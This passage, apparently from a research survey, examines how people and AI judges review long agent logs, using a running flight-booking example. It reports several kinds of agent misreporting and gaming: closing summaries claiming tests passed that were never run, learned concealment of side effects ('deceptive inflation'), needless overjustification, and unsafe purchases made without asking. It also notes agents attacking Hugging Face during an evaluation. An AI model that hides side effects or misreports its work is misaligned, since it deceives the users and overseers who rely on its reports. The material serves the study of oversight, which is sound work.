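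At least two people completed the task independently for 294 of the runs, giving 310 pairs of answers. The two people chose the same step in 40.3% of pairs and steps more than 20 apart in 38.1%. Near misses explain little of the disagreement, because the two choices were within five steps of each other in only 31 of the 185 pairs that disagreed.

Much of the disagreement about which step was the decisive error came from disagreement about who was responsible. Two annotators chose the same step 59.0% of the time when they blamed the same role, but only 3.8% of the time when they blamed different roles. If a planner gives a bad instruction and another agent carries it out, Zhang and colleagues count the instruction as the decisive error. If the instruction is vague, an annotator has to decide whether the second agent should still have acted correctly.

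Several steps can seem responsible for one failure, as in a travel-planning run whose itinerary went over budget. One agent misread nightly hotel prices as totals for two nights. It recorded the first wrong price at step 73 and made the same mistake at step 74 with the hotel the team eventually chose. It recommended that hotel at step 83, and another agent built a budget around the wrong price at step 86. A checking agent then approved the budget. The official label is step 73, where the misreading first appeared, but the itinerary went over budget because of the price recorded at step 74.

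Annotators may also have different moments in mind when they look for the cause of a failure. *Failure as a Process*, another benchmark, by Zhang and colleagues, separately marks the decisive error, the point after which the agent can't recover, and the first visible sign of trouble. In Ms Ito's run, the decisive error is adding the insurance at step 9. The agent could still have removed the insurance before paying at step 10.

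Qi and colleagues report much higher agreement on their own benchmark, TrajErrBench, which has 400 customer-service runs from τ²-Bench and 86 coding runs from SWE-bench Pro. Three people labelled each run. Fleiss' kappa was 0.91 for the customer-service runs and 0.67 for the coding runs. The studies differ in several ways that affect these figures:

| | LongRCA Bench | TrajErrBench, customer service | TrajErrBench, coding |
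|---|---|---|---|
| Average length | 156 steps | 29 steps | 120 steps |
| Who acted | Several roles | One agent | One agent |
| Annotators saw AI models' suggested answers | No | Yes | Yes |
| Runs dropped for lack of agreement before measuring it | None reported | None reported | 24 of 110 |
| Pairs choosing the same step | 40.3% | 91.2% | 66.7% |

Dropping runs raised the agreement figure for coding. Qi and colleagues started with 110 coding runs and kept only the ones where at least two of the three annotators chose the same step. Each remaining run has at least one agreeing pair out of three, so agreement could not have fallen below 33%. The 24 dropped runs had no agreeing pairs, and including them lowers the figure from 66.7% to about 52%.

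That is still higher than 40.3%, and the help given to annotators may explain part of the difference. Qi and colleagues showed all annotators the same suggestions from three AI models, along with details of the failure, such as which tests the code failed. This could have helped annotators find the right step, or just led them to the same one. On the coding runs, the models' suggestions matched the final label only 31% to 56% of the time, so annotators often rejected them. Zhang and colleagues gave their annotators the official result and factual summaries of what happened, but no suggestions about the cause.

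The customer-service runs are also much shorter and involve only one agent, so there are fewer steps to choose from and no other agent that could have made the error. Neither study varied one of these factors while holding the others constant, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

Some coding runs may have no decisive error, because SWE-bench Pro's tests sometimes reject correct code. If an agent's fix was correct, annotators looking for its mistake would probably disagree about which step was wrong. Zhang and colleagues let annotators blame the task only when its instructions explicitly contradict the tests.

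Models find the decisive error less reliably than people. On the full LongRCA Bench, DeepSeek V4 Flash chose the benchmark's official answer for the decisive step in 7.6% of runs when it read the whole log at once. This rose to 24.1% with a method that first retrieves the suspicious steps, then checks whether each mistake came from an earlier instruction. On the 294 runs with several annotations, the method agreed with a randomly chosen annotator 23.5% of the time, while two annotators agreed in 40.3% of pairs. With stronger models, the method's best result was 31.5%, on a smaller sample of 200 runs.

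In TrajDebug, a method from Qi and colleagues, a model must quote the evidence for every error and track whether the agent repaired it, and only then choose the decisive error. Across seven sets of runs, the method found the decisive step 34.1% of the time on average, compared with 25.7% for the same model without it. On the coding runs, it found the decisive step in 21 of 86 cases (24.4%).

A diagnosis may still help if it names the wrong step but describes the problem well. Qi and colleagues had an agent retry the tasks it had failed, using TrajDebug's feedback on the failed runs. Its average success rate across two customer-service sets and one coding set rose from 78.1% to 88.9%. With feedback from a model that simply read the failed run, the rate rose to 87.3%, so most of the gain didn't depend on TrajDebug's more careful search. Some of the gain may have come from the second attempt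 alone. The agent retried only failed tasks, so its score couldn't fall, and the comparison doesn't include a retry without feedback.

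## Finding side effects that the verdict or the log leaves out

A reviewer who doesn't notice the insurance can't mark step 9 of Ms Ito's run as wrong. A side effect can escape notice in three ways, and they need different remedies.

The log may show the purchase even though the evaluator does not check for it, as with the earlier checker that did not check the bill. Adding a test for the purchase fixes this.

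The evaluator may also look for unwanted purchases but miss the insurance. Suppose the booking is part of a 300-step run in which the agent also reserves a hotel and moves three meetings. The only traces of the insurance might be one line on a checkout page and a total that is $18 too high.

In other cases, the log may contain no trace of the side effect. Suppose the agent declines the insurance, but the payment page has a pre-ticked box just below the part the screenshot captured. The box enrols Ms Ito in the airline's travel club, which is free for a month and then costs 15 dollars a month. The agent pays without scrolling down, and the confirmation mentions only the flight. Reading the log more carefully won't reveal the membership, so the evaluator needs evidence from somewhere else.

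### How well AI judges find side effects

Lù and colleagues asked the AI judges in AgentRewardBench, their set of expert-labelled web runs, the same question as the annotators: did the agent perform unnecessary actions that could lead to unintended side effects? The published recall figures imply that the annotators said yes for 72 of the 1,106 test runs, or 6.5%. That number also makes it possible to estimate how many runs each judge flagged. All the judges below saw the agent's actions and reasoning, and some also saw the final page:

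| Judge | View of the final page | Runs flagged | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | None | 69% | 76.4% | 7.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | Text outline | 64% | 70.8% | 7.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | Screenshot | 32% | 31.9% | 6.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | Both | 32% | 31.9% | 6.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Screenshot | 21% | 44.4% | 14.1% |

GPT-4o mini's precision was about 7% with every input, so only about one in 14 of its flags marked a real side effect. That is barely better than flagging runs at random, which would give a precision of 6.5%. With the screenshot, GPT-4o mini flagged 32% of all runs and caught 32% of the side effects. Its recall was higher without the screenshot mostly because it flagged more runs.

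A training filter based on these flags would achieve little. Discarding every run that GPT-4o mini flagged without seeing the final page would remove 69% of the data, and 5.0% of the remaining runs would still have side effects. Discarding the runs flagged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had the highest precision of any judge in the study, would remove 21% of the data and leave side effects in 4.6% of the rest.

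The wording of the question may be part of the problem, because almost any wasted click "could" lead to a side effect. The judges were much better at spotting repetition. One built on GPT-4o caught 97% of the runs in which the agent got stuck in a loop, with 80% precision. Loops occurred in about half of the runs, far more often than side effects, which makes high precision easier to achieve. A judge can also spot a loop from the list of actions alone, but to find a side effect it has to compare each action with what the user wanted.

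Recall can be misleading even when it looks respectable. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) demonstrates this with simulated customer-support runs. Mohammadi inserted one fault into each of a set of correct runs, then showed a 14-billion-parameter judge only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. Four types of fault left the reply unchanged, and the judge flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs that contained them. Since the original, fault-free runs gave the judge exactly the same text, it must have flagged them just as often, so its recall on these faults came entirely from a general tendency to flag runs.

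Mohammadi therefore recommends a measure called paired discrimination:

paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their fault-free originals flagged

For those four fault types it is zero. Across all faults that, like the insurance, left the task's outcome intact, the judge's recall was 45%, but it flagged the faulty runs only about 5 percentage points more often than the clean ones (a paired discrimination of 0.048).

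Newer judges seem to do better, but not well enough to rely on. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested several on runs from AgentRewardBench. Those that write out their verdicts had F1 scores of 27% to 34% on side effects, compared with a best of 21.4% in the original study. An F1 of 27% requires a precision of at least 16%, or at most about six flags for each correct one. The new test had only 19 real cases, though, so catching one more would raise a judge's recall by five points. A small model that outputs a probability instead of a written verdict never estimated the chance of a side effect at more than 42.5%, so it flagged nothing at the usual threshold of 50%.

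*ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) asked judges a broader question, whether each of 1,000 synthetic runs was safe. GPT-5.4 identified unsafe runs with 68.5% precision and 87.1% recall, and Gemini 3 Flash with 79.3% and 71.0%. But about half of these runs were unsafe. If each judge made errors at the same rates on a set where only 6.5% of runs were unsafe, their precision would fall to about 13% and 21%. A reviewer would then have to check roughly eight runs flagged by GPT-5.4, or five flagged by Gemini, to find one that was unsafe.

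### Why a rubric can't list every unwanted act

A rubric for Ms Ito's booking can list what should happen, because the user said what she wanted, but it can't list every unwanted side effect. The agent could upgrade the seat, cancel the return flight, overwrite Ms Ito's phone number or apply for the airline's credit card. A rubric with a criterion for each of these could still omit one for the travel club.

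A long list of prohibitions also distorts the score. In the earlier rubric, the insurance run had 9 points out of 10 before the search for side effects. If the rubric had also included 20 prohibitions worth one point each, the agent would have broken one and earned 19 points for the rest, bringing its score to 28 out of 30, or 93%. Most of those points would be for not doing things it had no reason to do.

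A single general criterion, such as "cause no side effects", applies to every side effect but doesn't help the judge find them. In a separate pass after the run, like the Universal Verifier's, the evaluator can concentrate on actions that change something, such as purchases, deletions, messages and edited settings. In Ms Ito's run, those are the date change, the insurance, the payment and the email. The evaluator then has to match each one to some part of the request, and no part of it covers the insurance.

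This makes a buried side effect easier to find, since checking four actions takes less attention than checking twelve or three hundred. It doesn't help with the travel club, because the payment looks the same in the log whether or not the box was ticked.

### Comparing the environment before and after

An evaluator can find the membership by comparing the airline's database before and after the run. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) does this for 258 tasks in a set of simulated apps. Each task lists the records that the agent should create, update or delete. A program compares the two states, pairs each actual change with the most similar expected one, and calculates an F1 score from precision (the share of actual changes that were expected) and recall (the share of expected changes that happened). If anything changes in a table that the task doesn't mention, the score is zero.

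For Ms Ito's booking, the expected changes might be a new date, a payment and an email. If the agent leaves the box ticked, a new record also appears in the table of club members. That table isn't mentioned in the task, so the run scores zero, whatever is in the log.

The score for the insurance purchase depends on where the airline stores policies. If they have their own table, the run scores zero again. If they are records in a table that the task mentions, the agent has made four changes, three of them expected. Its precision is 0.75 and its recall is 1, so it scores 0.86. A developer who accepted runs above 0.8 would include this run, and the insurance purchase with it, in the training data.

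Ma and colleagues found that high-scoring runs often contained mistakes. They also had an AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, assess each run on five criteria, including the absence of side effects. Among runs that scored at least 0.8 on the comparison, the judge failed 52% of GPT-5.4's and 48% of Claude Opus 4.5's. Many of these failures were due to wrong details and missed instructions, but the judge also found side effects in 32 of GPT-5.4's high-scoring runs and 22 of Claude Opus 4.5's.

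Their results also suggest how many bad runs a developer would accept if she never checked for side effects. GPT-5.4 met the other four criteria in 127 runs, and 20 of those, about one in six, had a side effect. Claude Opus 4.5 met them in 138 runs, of which 12 had a side effect. These counts rely on the judge's labels. In a sample of 100 runs, the judge passed only 2 of the 56 that people had failed, but people gave each run a single overall verdict, so the comparison doesn't test the judge's accuracy on side effects.

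State comparison can miss side effects too. At step 4, the agent opened another passenger's record. The passenger might well object, but the comparison shows no difference because opening the record changed nothing in the database. It also shows no difference if an agent deletes a file and restores it before the end. Some differences it does show are harmless, such as a new login time, so somebody has to decide which ones to ignore.

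The comparison also doesn't identify the step that caused a change. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a paper on AI judges of agents that handle transactions, makes this point about checks that compare a database with its intended final state. To label step 10 as the mistake, a reviewer has to trace the new membership record back through the log.

The most serious limitation of a before-and-after comparison is that it covers only the systems someone chose to record. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Neither the evaluation's score nor a before-and-after comparison of the test environment would have shown the harm, because it occurred outside that environment.

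### Marking the steps where the agent should have asked

An evaluator can also look for moments when the agent should have stopped to consult the user. Awadallah and colleagues' filter for Fara-1.5 does this at critical points. In ATBench, Li and colleagues count acting without enough confirmation or consent, for example when spending money, as a type of failure.

The advantage is that a reviewer can label the unapproved payment at step 10 as a mistake even if she never notices the insurance. Asking for approval also gives the user a chance to object to the total. But it wouldn't have prevented the club membership, because the agent didn't know about the box and couldn't have mentioned it.

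An agent that learns to ask before every click is useless, so an evaluator must also recognise when a question is unnecessary. *AURA-EVAL* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) defines this using two sets of actions. Let F be the actions that would carry out the request, and S the actions that would avoid the risk. If some action is in both sets, the agent can safely go ahead. If F ∩ S is empty, it should ask, suggest an alternative or refuse.

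In Ms Ito's case, suppose the user has already approved the change fee. The agent can then decline the insurance and pay without asking, because both sets contain that action. But if the airline changed dates only for insured passengers, the agent couldn't move the flight without buying insurance, so it should go back to the user.

Shang and colleagues used 157 recorded runs to test whether agents behave this way. They cut each run where the risk first appeared, and some again just before the risky action, then asked a model what it would do next. They also created variations, including pairs with the same request where only one version had a safe way to fulfil it. This gave 1,249 test cases. AI judges labelled each response by type, such as going ahead, asking for confirmation or refusing, and separately as safe or unsafe.

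The leading commercial models acted unsafely in 5% to 7% of cases when a safe way existed, and in 27% to 40% when none did. General-purpose open-weight models acted unsafely in 58% to 83% of cases when no safe way existed. Agents also seemed to rely on other people's safeguards. When Shang and colleagues removed the chance for someone to review an action before it took effect, 52.3% of previously safe cases became unsafe. Reviewers should therefore look especially closely when a website charges the card without a confirmation page.

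These figures describe how agents act, and it's less clear how well a judge can find the same mistakes in a finished run. In ATBench, GPT-5.4 named the correct type of failure in only 13.5% of unsafe runs, though acting without confirmation was one of the easier types. Some of the low score reflects unclear categories, since people agreed on the type only 67.3% of the time.

### What an agent learns from a reviewer who sees only part of the run

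If a reviewer can't see a side effect, her feedback can make the agent more likely to cause it again. Lang, Foote and colleagues analyse this problem mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024).

They assume that a reviewer compares runs much as in the Bradley-Terry model, but judges each run by what she believes happened. Let G(s) be the true value of run s, and o the part of it that she sees. Several different runs could have produced o, and she gives each possible run s′ a probability B(s′ | o). The value she assigns is the average over those possibilities:

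G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o) × G(s′)

A standard training method treats the evaluator's choices as if she had seen everything, so it learns G_obs instead of G. The agent then learns to produce runs that look good to her.

Suppose that joining the travel club also reduces the change fee, and that the reviewer sees the fee but not the box. A run with a lower fee is worth 9 points to her if the reduction is an ordinary discount, but only 5 if it comes with a membership. A run at the full fee is worth 8 without the membership and 4 with it. The agent can also prove that there is no membership by opening every page of Ms Ito's account, but the delay lowers the run's value to 7.

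A trusting reviewer thinks that a lower fee has a 10% chance of hiding a membership and that a full fee never does. A suspicious reviewer puts these chances at 90% and 50%:

| Run | True value | Trusting reviewer | Suspicious reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fee, no membership | 8 | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| Lower fee, hidden membership | 5 | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| Full fee, no membership, with proof | 7 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

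The first run is the best, but neither reviewer gives it the highest score. The trusting reviewer scores the run with the hidden membership higher, at 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 5 = 8.6. By the Bradley-Terry formula, she would choose that run over the first about 65% of the time. Training on her choices would teach the agent to leave the box ticked. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, although the agent need not intend to deceive anyone.

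The suspicious reviewer prefers the run with proof because she underestimates the ordinary run by 2 points. The agent therefore learns to spend time reassuring her, even though the user would have been better off without the delay. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification.

They prove that at least one of these two problems must occur whenever training on such feedback leads to the wrong behaviour, provided that the same run always looks the same to the reviewer. A run's apparent value equals its true value, plus any overestimate, minus any underestimate. So if the agent's new behaviour looks better than the best behaviour but is actually worse, the overestimate has grown or the underestimate has shrunk.

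Collecting more comparisons doesn't solve this, because the theorem already assumes unlimited data. Direct preference optimisation has the same weakness. Developers can sometimes correct for the reviewer's beliefs if they know what those beliefs are. Lang and colleagues built them into the training method in four small simulations. The agent found the best behaviour in three, although the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, an agent installing software could hide error messages. A successful installation left the same log whether or not the agent had chosen to hide them, so the training method couldn't learn from the reviewer's choices which she would prefer.

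The model is idealised because its reviewer weighs probabilities correctly and values every outcome accurately, and real reviewers do neither. Lang and colleagues expect the problems to be at least as bad in practice. But real reviewers can also learn from experience, which the fixed beliefs in the table don't reflect.

Lang and colleagues suggest, as one remedy, combining many quick reviews of partial evidence with a few slower reviews of all the evidence. For Ms Ito's airline, a developer could compare the database before and after a random sample of runs and give the reviewer the results. Once the reviewer believes that more than a quarter of the lower fees hide a membership, she will value those runs at less than 8. If the sample also shows that runs at the full fee have no hidden side effects, she will value the ordinary run at 8 and no longer need the proof.

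## Organising human review of long logs

Lang and colleagues' remedy depends on a few reviews of all the evidence, each of which can take hours. Reviewers also miss errors visible on their screens, so a developer who pays for careful review still has to find out how many errors the reviewers caught.

### How long a review takes

In *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026), three experienced data scientists checked AI judges' criticisms of agents. A customer-service run took them about 20 minutes and a data-science run about 30. Unlike most reviewers, they looked only at steps where a judge had reported an error. This saved time, but it can't reveal errors that every judge missed.

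A full review can take hours. Pisupati and colleagues cite an estimate that annotating a SWE-bench run takes about two hours, while an experienced engineer would need about one hour to do the task. Wang and colleagues report 5 to 20 hours per task for OSWorld-Pro, where annotators answered up to four questions about every step. The whole dataset of 305 tasks took more than 5,000 person-hours, or over 16 hours per task.

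At these speeds, people can't score every run in reinforcement learning. Cui and colleagues needed about 96,000 verdicts for their training, which would take 32,000 hours at 20 minutes each, or a year's work for about 16 people. Developers therefore use human labels mostly to test or train an automatic evaluator. A mistake that reviewers make consistently can end up in all of that evaluator's verdicts.

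### What people miss in a list of steps

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies of how well people find an agent's errors. The studies used Magentic-UI, a research interface that lists the agent's plan and actions beside screenshots of its browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had used agents before.

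In the first study, participants supervised three tasks at once and could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser or try again. The result was wrong in 1 of 9 completed attempts to put a pizza in an online cart, 5 of 10 attempts to collect a website's tuna appetisers in a file, and 10 of 12 attempts to work out what a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes.

In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the log listed three items as added and the participant believed this, although the cart contained only two. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway.

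The second study tested three shorter displays of finished runs. One was a flowchart of the agent's actions. Another was a short explanation with links to the supporting screenshots. The third was a checklist of the task's requirements, with a list of assumptions the agent had made. Participants judged three answers with each display, two wrong and one right:

| Display | Judged correctly when the answer was wrong | Judged correctly when the answer was right |
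|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% |
| Explanation with links | 52% | 83% |
| Checklist | 65% | 100% |

Participants used each display on different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. But when they accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable, which suggests why the flowchart did badly. A flowchart of Ms Ito's booking would look reasonable too, because searching, changing the date, paying and sending the ticket are the right steps in the right order, and even the insurance could look like a normal part of buying a flight.

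For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added the checklist to the full log and linked each item to the relevant steps and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the original one. They had about five minutes per answer, and half the answers were wrong. The counts in the first two rows below follow from the published percentages:

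| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when missing one (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new display raised overall accuracy from 73% to 77%, but only because participants stopped rejecting correct answers. They caught no more errors than before, and those who missed an error were more confident that the answer was correct. With so few participants, the time saving could be due to chance, and the rise in confidence is barely distinguishable from chance. Participants could use a browser, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a benefit of the new display.

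One likely cause of the false confidence is that the checklist repeated the agent's mistakes. The researchers wrote it by hand from the agent's account, so if the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the checklist showed a green tick. A tool that generates such checklists from the agent's log could do the same. A reviewer of Ms Ito's booking might see ticks for the date, the payment and the email, but no line for the insurance.

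Some disagreements in these studies reflected preferences rather than mistakes. One participant noticed that the agent had found only five of six recipes and considered that good enough. Three saw that the aquarium's prices changed from day to day and wanted different calculations, such as using the average price or the highest. A user can settle such questions herself, but a hired reviewer has to guess what the user would want unless the guidelines cover it.

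### Summaries that agents write for their readers

Many people read the agent's closing summary instead of the log. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) measured how much such summaries leave out, using recorded sessions of developers working with coding agents. Across 5,115 sessions, the final message mentioned 9.4% of the agent's actions on average. A typical session had 59 actions and a summary with four claims.

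A summary has to leave out most actions, and readers don't need to know about every file the agent opened. The 9.4% therefore doesn't measure how often summaries omit something important, such as an extra charge, but it does show how little information they give about what the agent did. When a language model tried to reconstruct the types of action from the summary alone, its F1 score averaged only 0.20. Summaries were almost as sparse in sessions where developers kept the agent's code as in those where they later changed or removed some of it, so a sparse summary is only a weak warning sign.

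In their summaries, some agents also claimed results that their logs didn't support. One agent reported that all tests passed, but it had only searched the test files and never run them. Another said it had submitted a set of changes for review, but according to its log it had only inspected an automated test run and read files. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich don't estimate how common this is, because the verdicts of the model they used to check claims agreed poorly with their own hand-checking (kappa of 0.185) and were too lenient towards the agents.

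Comparing the summary with the agent's original plan can mislead a reviewer who is looking for problems. The further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its summary tended to resemble the plan instead of the log, so the two can match even when the agent did something else. In Ms Ito's case, both might mention only the date change and the email, and the reviewer would have to read the actions themselves to find the insurance.

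### When an AI verifier points out the mistake

A second opinion from an AI evaluator may help a reviewer who has missed something. Rosset and colleagues tested this with outside annotators who labelled 106 web runs. After ten practice runs with known answers, at least two annotators judged each run separately, using the task, the log and a rubric without scores. The annotators then saw the Universal Verifier's scores and reasons and recorded whether they agreed with them.

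The annotators changed 34 of their verdicts on outcomes (16.6%). Of these changes, 31 were from success to failure, and all but one brought the annotator into agreement with the verifier. They also changed 25 verdicts on the agent's process, 24 of them towards the verifier's assessment.

One annotator explained several of these changes. In one run, the user asked for the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met certain conditions. The agent applied the right filters, so the annotator trusted its choice, but the results showed a cheaper car. In another run, the agent found a list of neighbourhood maps but never gave it to the user. In a third, the annotator accepted a list of services at a parcel shop because they sounded typical, although no screenshot showed them. The annotator had rewarded work that looked plausible, much as the participants in the flowchart study did.

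These changes look like corrections, because anyone can check them against the screenshots. The published rates imply that the verifier rejected roughly 55 of the annotators' passing verdicts. If so, the annotators changed somewhat more than half of those verdicts and kept the rest, so they didn't simply defer to the verifier.

But the study can't show how many of the 34 changes were right. It had no comparison group that rechecked its verdicts unaided, and such a group might have found some of the same errors. It also didn't test how easily a wrong verdict with convincing reasons could mislead the annotators. The verifier tends to reject good runs, so some of its disagreements with the outside annotators' verdicts were probably mistaken or debatable.

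Seeing the verifier's reasons also made the annotators stricter, but not much more consistent. They disagreed about the outcome of 18 runs, down from 22, which raised raw agreement from 79% to 83%, a change Rosset and colleagues describe as a slight improvement. Kappa fell from 0.57 to 0.53, because the annotators were now failing many more runs and would have agreed more often by chance.

The opposite risk is anchoring, where a reviewer stays too close to a suggested answer. In pilot studies for AgentProcessBench, people labelled complicated tasks inconsistently, so Fan and colleagues showed the annotators labels from three AI models. The final labels differed from each model's on roughly 30% of steps, so the annotators didn't simply copy them. But the suggestions could still have misled them on steps where all three models made the same mistake.

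Some labelling tools make annotators more likely to anchor on a model's answers. In *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026), a tool for labelling agent logs, a model can answer every question about a run before the annotator starts, and the annotator then edits its answers. This is quick, but an annotator who misses a detail in the log may leave a wrong label in place. The tool records whether a person or a model gave each answer, so a developer can at least count the suggestions nobody changed. Its reported agreement, a kappa of 0.82, is between two AI models on 22 answers, so it doesn't measure how well people label with the tool.

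In OSWorld-Pro, Wang and colleagues banned language models from the labelling work and checked for signs of their use, such as repetitive answers or suspiciously short working times.

### Fatigue and rare errors

Even without misleading suggestions, a reviewer's attention may fade over a 300-step log. Psychologists have studied fading attention since the 1940s, when Norman Mackworth tested how long people could stay alert in work like watching a radar screen. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), he had people watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of them after the first half-hour.

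People also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for a certain kind of object in cluttered images. Participants missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. A person who rarely finds anything gets used to answering "no" and stops looking sooner.

Side effects are similarly rare. Lù and colleagues' annotators reported them in only 6.5% of web runs, though the true share may be higher if they missed some. A judge that correctly flagged a missed case would have been counted as wrong.

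Reviewing a log differs from these experiments because reviewers can stop, go back and look again. Step labels may also help them concentrate by requiring an answer at every step. In OSWorld-Pro, two people who independently labelled the same steps agreed very closely, even though the work took many hours. This suggests long reviews can be reliable when trained people do them in a structured way, but it doesn't show whether the annotators missed more towards the end.

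Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how reviewers' accuracy changes over the course of an agent log. The nearest evidence is a study of four software engineers, cited by Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, in which they became less engaged as a task went on and overlooked details in a coding assistant's output. Four people are too few to estimate an error rate, and they were using the assistant, not labelling finished runs.

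### Agreement on chat answers and on runs

Published figures don't show reviewers agreeing less about runs than about chat answers, even though long logs might make people less reliable. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on people's rankings of its answers. Their paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, reports that two labellers agreed on which answer was better about 73% of the time. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reports 81% agreement between people, excluding ties.

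| What people judged | Question | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT's answers | Which is better? | 73% |
| MT-Bench answers, without ties | Which is better? | 81% |
| Rosset and colleagues' web runs, before seeing the verifier | Did the agent succeed? | 79% |
| The same web runs | Did the agent work well? | 73% |
| Lù and colleagues' web runs | Did the agent succeed? | 89% |

Reviewers who follow the same guidelines should agree more often on whether Ms Ito's flight moved to 14 May than on which chat answer is better, because the flight question has a definite answer. Two people may prefer different chat answers because one likes more detail, and both can be right. The chat figures are also several years old, and answers from newer models may be harder to tell apart.

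Agreement on runs was lower when Rosset and colleagues asked about the quality of the work. Their annotators scored each run from 0 to 1 against the same rubric, and their scores differed by 0.21 on average. With a pass mark of 0.8, a difference of that size often changes whether a run passes. Two reviewers who score Ms Ito's run at 0.75 and 0.96 may have noticed nearly the same things and still give it opposite labels.

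### Two reviewers can make the same mistake

High agreement can also hide errors, because two reviewers who miss the same mistake will give the same label. Lù and colleagues' annotators agreed with each other 89% of the time on the runs that two of them labelled, but an expert on Rosset and colleagues' team rejected 8 of 30 runs that the annotators had marked as successful.

The re-check is limited because one expert did it, following their own team's guidelines, on a small sample of 30 runs. The sample also excluded runs that had reached the step limit. If the 30 runs are typical of the ones the expert sampled from, the share of wrongly passed runs could be anywhere from about 14% to 44%. Even the lower figure would affect judges' scores on this benchmark, because a judge that correctly rejected the eight runs would have lost recall for doing so.

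In the third user study, people missed 11 of 24 wrong answers, or 46%. If two reviewers each miss 46% of errors independently, both will miss the same error 21% of the time (0.46 × 0.46). They will disagree on about half of the errors, and a third person can then look at those more closely. If the third person always settles the disagreement correctly, adding a second reviewer could reduce missed errors from 46% to 21%.

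In practice the improvement would be smaller, because reviewers' mistakes aren't independent. An error that is hard for one person to see, such as one in a single line on a checkout page, is usually hard for others to see too.

### A working protocol

No study has tested a complete procedure for reviewing agent logs, but the evidence supports several practices. Before reviewing logs, reviewers should label a set of calibration runs with known answers (Rosset and colleagues used ten) and discuss their mistakes. These runs should include the cases that guidelines tend to leave open, such as whether an unrequested 18-dollar purchase makes a successful booking a failure. After training their three annotators, Pisupati and colleagues had them all label the same 15 runs before dividing up the rest, which showed whether the training had worked.

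A reviewer should start with the user's request and the actions that changed something, and check whether the request explains each change. For Ms Ito's booking, the reviewer would find nothing in the request that explains the insurance. She can then read the agent's closing message and compare it with what she found. If the task was to answer a question, that message is part of the result, but she still benefits from looking at the evidence first.

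At least some runs need two independent labels. Wang and colleagues originally planned for an experienced reviewer to comment on each annotator's work. Reviewers could point out particular faults but struggled to give thorough feedback on such long tasks. So the reviewer instead labelled the whole run before seeing the annotator's answers, and the software then highlighted the differences.

Double labels can also give a rough estimate of how many errors both reviewers missed. Suppose one reviewer finds 12 side effects in a batch of runs, another finds 10, and 6 are the same. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's 12, so her 10 are probably about half of all the side effects, which suggests a total of 20. Together they found 16, so they both missed about 4. The true number is likely to be higher because reviewers tend to miss the same side effects.

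An AI verifier's opinion is most useful after the reviewer has recorded her own verdict. If she then changes her mind, she should name the step or screenshot that convinced her, and the developer should keep both verdicts. The developer can occasionally show her a false objection, such as a claim that the agent chose the wrong date when it chose the right one. If she often accepts these, her other changes of mind are weak evidence that the verifier was right.

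A developer can plant errors to measure what reviewers catch unaided. The developer inserts a fault such as the insurance purchase into a clean run, gives the two versions to different reviewers and calculates their paired discrimination, as Mohammadi did with AI judges. If reviewers catch 35 of 50 planted errors, their detection rate is 70%, give or take about 13 percentage points. Planted errors should be about as rare as real ones, because reviewers who expect a fault in every other run will search harder than usual. The developer therefore has to mix the 50 errors into many hundreds of ordinary runs, which is affordable only in a large labelling project.

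The evidence doesn't support a precise limit on session length. Mackworth's results suggest a break after about half an hour, or roughly one run in Counsel. A reviewer working through a 20-hour task can stop whenever the agent finishes a subgoal, because she has less to remember at that point. Developers can plant errors early and late in the log, and early and late in a session, then compare the share that reviewers catch at each point. If reviewers catch 80% in the first half-hour and 60% in the third, the sessions are too long.

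## Using AI judges on long logs

An AI judge's accuracy tends to fall as the log gets longer, as Fan and colleagues found with step labels in AgentProcessBench. The one exception they report is Gemini 3 Flash Preview, whose accuracy stayed fairly stable when it reasoned before answering but fell a lot when it didn't. Judges often missed small factual errors in long messages, and they sometimes rejected correct steps for breaking rules that didn't exist.

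### How Plan-RewardBench tests judges

In Plan-RewardBench, Wang and colleagues' benchmark of tool-use runs, a judge chooses the better of two complete runs. Of the 1,171 pairs, 484 require the agent to plan a task with several parts, 361 require it to recover from a tool error or an empty result, 275 involve requests for which the available tools are unnecessary or inadequate, and 51 test whether it refuses harmful requests.

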